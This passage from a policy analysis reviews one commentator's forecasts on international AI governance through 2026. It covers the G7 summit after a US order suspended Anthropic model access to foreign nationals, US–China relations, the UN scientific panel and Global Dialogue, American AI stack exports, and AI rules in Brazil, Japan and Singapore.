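The summit's discussions went differently from what Scott expected, largely because of an order the US government sent Anthropic on 12 June, the day his article appeared. The order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

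Scott doesn't mention the order. His article gives a date but no time, and he had most likely finished it before the news came out, so it would be unfair to count the omission as a failed forecast. He described the underlying worry well, writing that allies were afraid of depending on American companies that had "shown a willingness to bend to the White House's political objectives". The order justified that fear, though Anthropic showed little willingness. It said publicly that the weakness the government had found was minor and that the order was a misunderstanding, but it had to obey.

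Macron said the decision had "clarified the stakes", because one government could "turn off the switch" (Nusca, *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*, 2026). The EU avoided a quarrel. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, told POLITICO that nobody raised the suspension "head-on" at the leaders' lunch with eleven technology executives (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026).

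Scott had expected a "stark contrast" between the American policy of exporting its AI stack and other countries' efforts to reduce their ties to US companies. In Évian, the allies' immediate concern was to regain access to American models. Leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced US models despite the restrictions, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The allies are still pursuing independence through several programmes that Bitter lists, but building alternatives takes years, and they wanted to defend their networks in the meantime.

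### What the executives proposed

*Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to help set standards for testing models. It also reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that the US would lead the forum and that agreed standards could help other countries keep their access to frontier models. The other companies did not immediately respond to Axios. Two anonymous sources told CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Quartz (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported that Amodei wanted governments to jointly restrict chip sales to China and agree on who could use the most powerful models.

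All three companies had an interest in this because they sell to the governments in question, and agreed standards would make it harder for Washington to cut off their customers suddenly. Mensch told POLITICO that owning and enforcing the standards was a way to "become unassailable" in other countries. His company competes with the three, so he has a commercial reason to object, but the objection is a good one. If access to American models depends on standards that Americans lead in writing, other governments will find it difficult to reject those standards.

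The lunch produced no binding commitments. Macron said the G7 would create a platform where democracies could define standards, and planned a ministerial meeting for September to work on it.

This fits poorly with Scott's explanation that the text was weak because Washington opposed multilateral agreements that might undermine its industrial advantage. He was right about regulation, as French officials' complaints before the summit had suggested. But Trump attended the lunch with three cabinet members, and Axios reported that they discussed coordinating global standards under American leadership. The administration seems to object to others writing rules for its companies but to be fairly open to rules it can write itself.

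G7 governments continued to discuss the idea after the summit. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the chair issued a statement on frontier AI security that raised the option of a high-level expert group, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026). This is a modest result for four months' work, because a chair's statement needs less agreement than a communiqué.

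On 9 November 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes safe and widely available AI as a "common responsibility". Less than two years earlier, France had dropped the word "safety" from the name of the summit it hosted. Scott's judgement that competition had replaced safety as the governments' main concern described February 2025 well, but it needed revising by the end of 2026.

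## China, the United Nations and countries outside the West

In August 2023, Scott complained in his newsletter that the Global South was missing from the race to regulate AI, and he was right about the international forums. A year later, a UN advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including texts from the G7, the OECD and the first AI summits, and found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them. Only the G7 members had taken part in all seven. But some of the missing countries were already writing rules at home when Scott made his complaint. The president of Brazil's Senate had introduced a comprehensive AI bill in May 2023.

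Scott first acknowledged in June 2026, when he reviewed his mistakes, that he had overlooked such work. Before then, he often described countries outside the West as caught between Washington and Beijing, so his view of them depended on what he expected those two governments to do.

### From "digital Cold War" to "managed incoherence"

Scott later recalled that after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, it had seemed safe to predict that Trump would treat China as harshly as in his first term. Scott expected more export controls and trade barriers to keep China from dominating AI, electric vehicles and quantum computing. He also expected that Middle Powers would have to weigh American hostility to China against their own need to deal with it.

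By June 2026 Scott had given up the idea of a "digital Cold War". After pleas from Nvidia, Washington had let the company ship some of its most advanced chips to China, but American bureaucracy and China's growing reluctance to rely on US chips then held up the trade. On 30 May, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that relations with China were better than they had been in many years. The next day, a unit of the Commerce Department issued guidance to stop the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms from buying restricted technology. Scott called this "managed incoherence" and said he had wrongly expected coherent thinking from American policymakers.

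Scott's evidence better supports the claim that the administration's policy is incoherent than the claim that it is being managed. Officials who want to sell chips and officials who want to withhold them may be prevailing at different times. Or the administration may see export controls as something to trade away, which would be coherent. Scott doesn't settle which explanation is right, but the difference matters to Middle Powers because an ally can plan around a government that bargains but not around one whose departments keep overruling each other.

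He had also started to change his mind earlier than his review suggests. In July 2025, Washington and Beijing published AI action plans three days apart, and Scott and five colleagues commented on them in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*. Scott wrote that the two governments might both benefit from "some form of détente", since both wanted widely accessible AI, better datasets and more energy infrastructure. This was a weak argument, because two rivals can both want bigger power grids without gaining anything from building them together. His suggestion of shared public health datasets was better, since he could point to existing cooperation.

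The Cold War comparison had never fitted the UN very well. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among its many co-sponsors. That July, it adopted a non-binding resolution on helping developing countries build AI capabilities. China led that resolution, as Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #168* (2024) reported, and the US co-sponsored it.

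The US-China talks of May 2026 are weaker evidence against Scott's old view than they appear. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI risk. Possible subjects included unexpected model behaviour, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source models by non-state groups, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. Scott wrote afterwards that the two sides had "mulled" greater cooperation on AI governance, but that the details were unclear. Even a firm agreement wouldn't have refuted his old view, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control during the Cold War itself. The chip sales are stronger evidence, because a government determined to hold back a rival's technology would be unlikely to sell it the best tools.

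### The forecast about China and the internet

In January 2026, Scott predicted that China would take a leading position in internet governance, especially within UN agencies. He was referring to the internet's technical standards and did not mention AI.

For decades, governments have worked with engineers, companies and civil society groups to settle how the internet works, an arrangement known as multistakeholder governance. China wants governments to make the decisions. The United States used to resist this, but Scott argued that the Trump administration had abandoned such negotiations and no other democracy had taken its place. Meanwhile, China had won over many Global Majority countries, which have most of the votes in the UN. He therefore expected China to spend 2026 promoting state-led decisions in UN agencies, in preparation for the World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai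 in 2027.

Much of this is well founded. For *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet*, Lynch (2024) reviewed internal documents from the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. China prioritised national sovereignty and security in the talks and tried to weaken human rights protections for civil society. In the month of Scott's forecast, Trump ordered the US to leave 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

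The Shanghai conference is the weakest part of Scott's argument. Governments have divided up radio frequencies by treaty for more than a century, because signals cross borders and transmitters on the same frequency interfere. Engineers and campaigners never had a vote there, so a state-led decision takes nothing away from them. China doesn't set the agenda as host, because governments agreed most of it at the previous conference, in Dubai in 2023. In December 2025, only weeks before Scott wrote, the General Assembly also moved in the opposite direction from state-led governance by making the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society take part alongside governments, a permanent UN body.

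The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that runs the radio conference, deals with both internet standards and AI. It develops technical standards for AI and hosts the yearly AI for Good summit. A country that wins allies there on one subject may be able to draw on their support on the other. But that would need separate evidence from AI, and Scott's forecast shouldn't be counted as a prediction about AI governance.

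### What China has proposed for AI

China has made proposals on AI almost every year. War on the Rocks lists a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, an action plan for capacity building in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. According to Lingua Sinica, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented the 2023 initiative as an alternative to "using a single set of values as the sole standard" and proposed that China and Zambia set up a group at the UN to help developing countries build AI skills.

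The 2025 plan calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, but China is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Beijing to use the new body to agree positions with friendly governments before bringing them to the UN, though its functions were still unclear that May. Twenty-nine countries, about 15% of the UN's membership, signed its founding agreement in July. More than 140 had co-sponsored China's resolution two years earlier, so many governments that were willing to support the resolution are not ready to join the organisation.

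The United States has not joined either. It has convened its own group, Pax Silica, for a different technology initiative, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. A State Department spokesperson told Semafor that Chinese promises of partnership tend to "give way to dependency". America's allies also worry about becoming dependent on American technology.

China's appeal rests on products as well as speeches. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist who commented on the action plans alongside Scott, pointed to the "AI in a Box" packages that Huawei sells to governments, often with financing and followed by training that promotes Chinese approaches to regulation. Thibaut thought Washington had copied the product but not the patient diplomacy behind it. Another colleague, Iria Puyosa, added that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America often criticise their own governments for adopting Chinese-influenced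 data rules. A country's vote with China at the UN may therefore be weak evidence of what its people want.

### From advisory body to scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's current work on AI grew out of its High-Level Advisory Body, a group of 39 people from government, business, universities and civil society. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed them in October 2023 to propose how the world should govern the technology. In September 2024 they recommended, among other things, a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund for countries that lack computing power. They did not recommend an agency with enforcement powers, though they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew.

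World leaders promised the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact that same month. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. Both cover only non-military AI.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The experts serve three-year terms, CyberScoop reported. They come from every region and act in a personal capacity, according to UN News (2026). They summarise the evidence each year but do not prescribe policies. The panel published its first report on 1 July. According to the ITU, Guterres drew three lessons from it about the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over AI and the persuasiveness of AI-made falsehoods.

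Governments had five days to read the report before the first UN Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. According to the United Nations (2026), El Salvador and Estonia chaired the two-day meeting, which was open to all member states, companies, researchers and civil society. It could not adopt rules. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva the same week, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes her reply that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states".

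Critics say the UN is avoiding the hardest questions. The General Assembly had listed safe, secure and trustworthy AI first among the Dialogue's subjects, but in Geneva the organisers gave priority to opportunities and unequal access. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objects to the assumption that more access to AI is always good. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that if poorer countries get access by renting models and computing power from the same few companies, those companies will become more powerful. Still, many governments came to the Dialogue because they want more access, and an agenda that treated their wish as a mistake would have given them even less of a voice.

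Scott does not appear to have published a judgement of the advisory body, the panel or the Dialogue. He came closest in *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council policy brief in which he and Pan wrote that governance efforts at the UN and the G7 would continue although the rush to regulate had abated (Scott and Pan, 2026). The gap is surprising because Scott complained about the Global South's absence, and the Dialogue is the only one of the five forums where every country has a seat.

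The UN's first year of AI work only partly fits his January forecast, if one extends it to AI, though the American hostility is clear. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the United States was the only country to oppose it, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. At the UN in September 2026, Trump also rejected international AI regulation. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has such control, so the administration was objecting mostly to what they might become.

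China has gained from this. It aligned itself with developing countries at the launch, and *UN establishes global dialogue on AI governance, scientific panel on AI* (Hersey, 2025) credits it with leading their call for a more central UN role. Guterres spoke at China's own AI conference in Shanghai less than two weeks after the Dialogue opened. But China did not get a state-only forum, because companies and civil society have a formal role in the Dialogue, though Global Partners Digital finds they still face barriers to participating. Beijing also gives up very little by supporting bodies that cannot bind it. A better test of Chinese influence would be a UN decision on AI that China wanted and most Western governments opposed.

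### The American AI stack

The United States has competed with China more through AI exports than through the UN. Under an executive order of July 2025, American companies form consortia to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. Packages that the Commerce Department chooses to support can receive government-backed loans and guarantees. According to the New Lines Institute, the stated aim is to spread American standards and governance models along with the technology.

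Kratsios announced further details in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Scott and Pan, the American packages would include partner countries' leading AI companies, with financing through the World Bank and two US agencies. A new technology corps within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme, would help governments use AI in public services.

In January, Scott predicted that Washington would tie trade deals to promises not to pass comprehensive AI laws. Countries would have to accept both American infrastructure and the American dislike of regulation, or risk looking like enemies of US "AI dominance".

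So far, there is little evidence that countries are being forced to choose sides over AI laws. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 and still has a framework agreement with Washington that covers materials for AI. The US agreement with India refers to "pro-innovation regulation" and does not promise to avoid regulation. Scott noted in June that more than 20 national leaders had visited China so far in 2026, and that many of them had also visited the US.

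The choice of supplier is a more serious problem. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips and computing power are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, no middle power can match either country across the whole AI stack. Countries can therefore gradually lose practical control without formally picking a side, as their industries, hospitals and armies come to depend on foreign systems. In *The Politics of Inevitability*, Schoemaker (2026) adds the UN's approach as a third option, but thinks all three narrow the choices of states with little capacity of their own.

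Scott and Pan advise Washington to build "allied AI stacks" with partners, who would contribute what they do well, such as chip manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory or open-source models. They warn that allies fear an American "kill switch". Eleven days after the brief appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its best models.

The proposal is consistent with what Scott argued a year earlier. *Rethinking tech sovereignty*, from March 2025, contrasted governments that pour public money into national champions with those that specialise in what they can sell to the world and buy the rest from abroad. Scott preferred specialisation and feared that the alternative would lead to a "splinternet", an internet divided along national lines. But specialising is safe only if foreign suppliers keep selling, and the order to Anthropic made that harder to assume.

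Scott and Pan want Washington to present itself as the more reliable partner, while noting that Beijing offers Global Majority countries open-source models. The brief underrates the advantage these models give China. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens in Beijing or Washington, so it doesn't have to worry about someone switching it off, though it may still worry about censorship, hidden flaws or future updates.

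The brief also cites the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model of American leadership, to support its case for uniting allies against Chinese influence. But the treaty's history supports the opposite conclusion, because the Soviet Union, America's main rival, helped draft it and signed it on the first day, and the treaty would have been worth little without Soviet participation.

### Brazil, Japan and Singapore

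Scott gave three examples of the "growing stable of AI legislation" that he had missed outside the West.

| Country | Approach | What a company risks by ignoring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | A bill close to the EU's AI Act, with company risk assessments and several regulators for different uses of AI | Nothing yet; Brazil had not enacted the bill by June 2026 |
| Japan | Public money for AI research, rules developed with companies, and voluntary guidelines | Official guidance, requests for information and public shaming, but no fines |
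| Singapore | A governance framework for AI agents, and work on standards that other countries could also use | No fine under the framework itself; possibly lost business if customers adopt the standards |

The three governments want different things. Brazil's lawmakers are trying to control the risks of particular uses of AI, much as the EU planned to before it postponed part of its own law. Japan mainly wants more AI research and use, so it regulates lightly. Singapore is too small to impose rules on foreign developers, but it could profit from becoming their source of standards.

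Scott anticipated the objection that much of this is voluntary guidance, but he gave it too little weight. His examples appear under the heading "The era of AI regulation is not over", yet when he wrote, none could have led to a fine for an AI company. He had also dismissed the Paris communiqué in advance as not worth much, and by that standard Singapore's framework isn't worth much either.

A national regulator can follow up on voluntary guidance in ways that a summit cannot, for example by writing it into public contracts or turning it into law if companies ignore it. Japan's officials can also single out a company and demand an explanation. A large firm that depends on its reputation in Japan may well take that seriously, though a small foreign developer probably won't.

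Scott could have avoided the problem by choosing other countries. South Korea's comprehensive AI law was already in force, as was Vietnam's, which took effect in March 2026. China has had binding rules for public chatbots since August 2023, including security assessments and strict content controls. Leaving China out is especially odd because he wrote so much about its ambitions abroad. His claim that AI regulation continues outside the West is well supported when these countries are included.

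His examples also do little to correct the bias he admitted. Japan belongs to the G7 and led the work on the Hiroshima code, which Scott's team had covered from Kyoto, and Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world. Only Brazil resembles the countries whose absence he had noticed in 2023. Most of those countries still have no AI law, and many have little say in how companies build the models they use. In his March 2025 newsletter, Scott published maps showing how little of the data in common AI training sets came from Africa and South America. A law in Kenya or Peru could restrict a model trained on such data, but it wouldn't make the model better at local languages.
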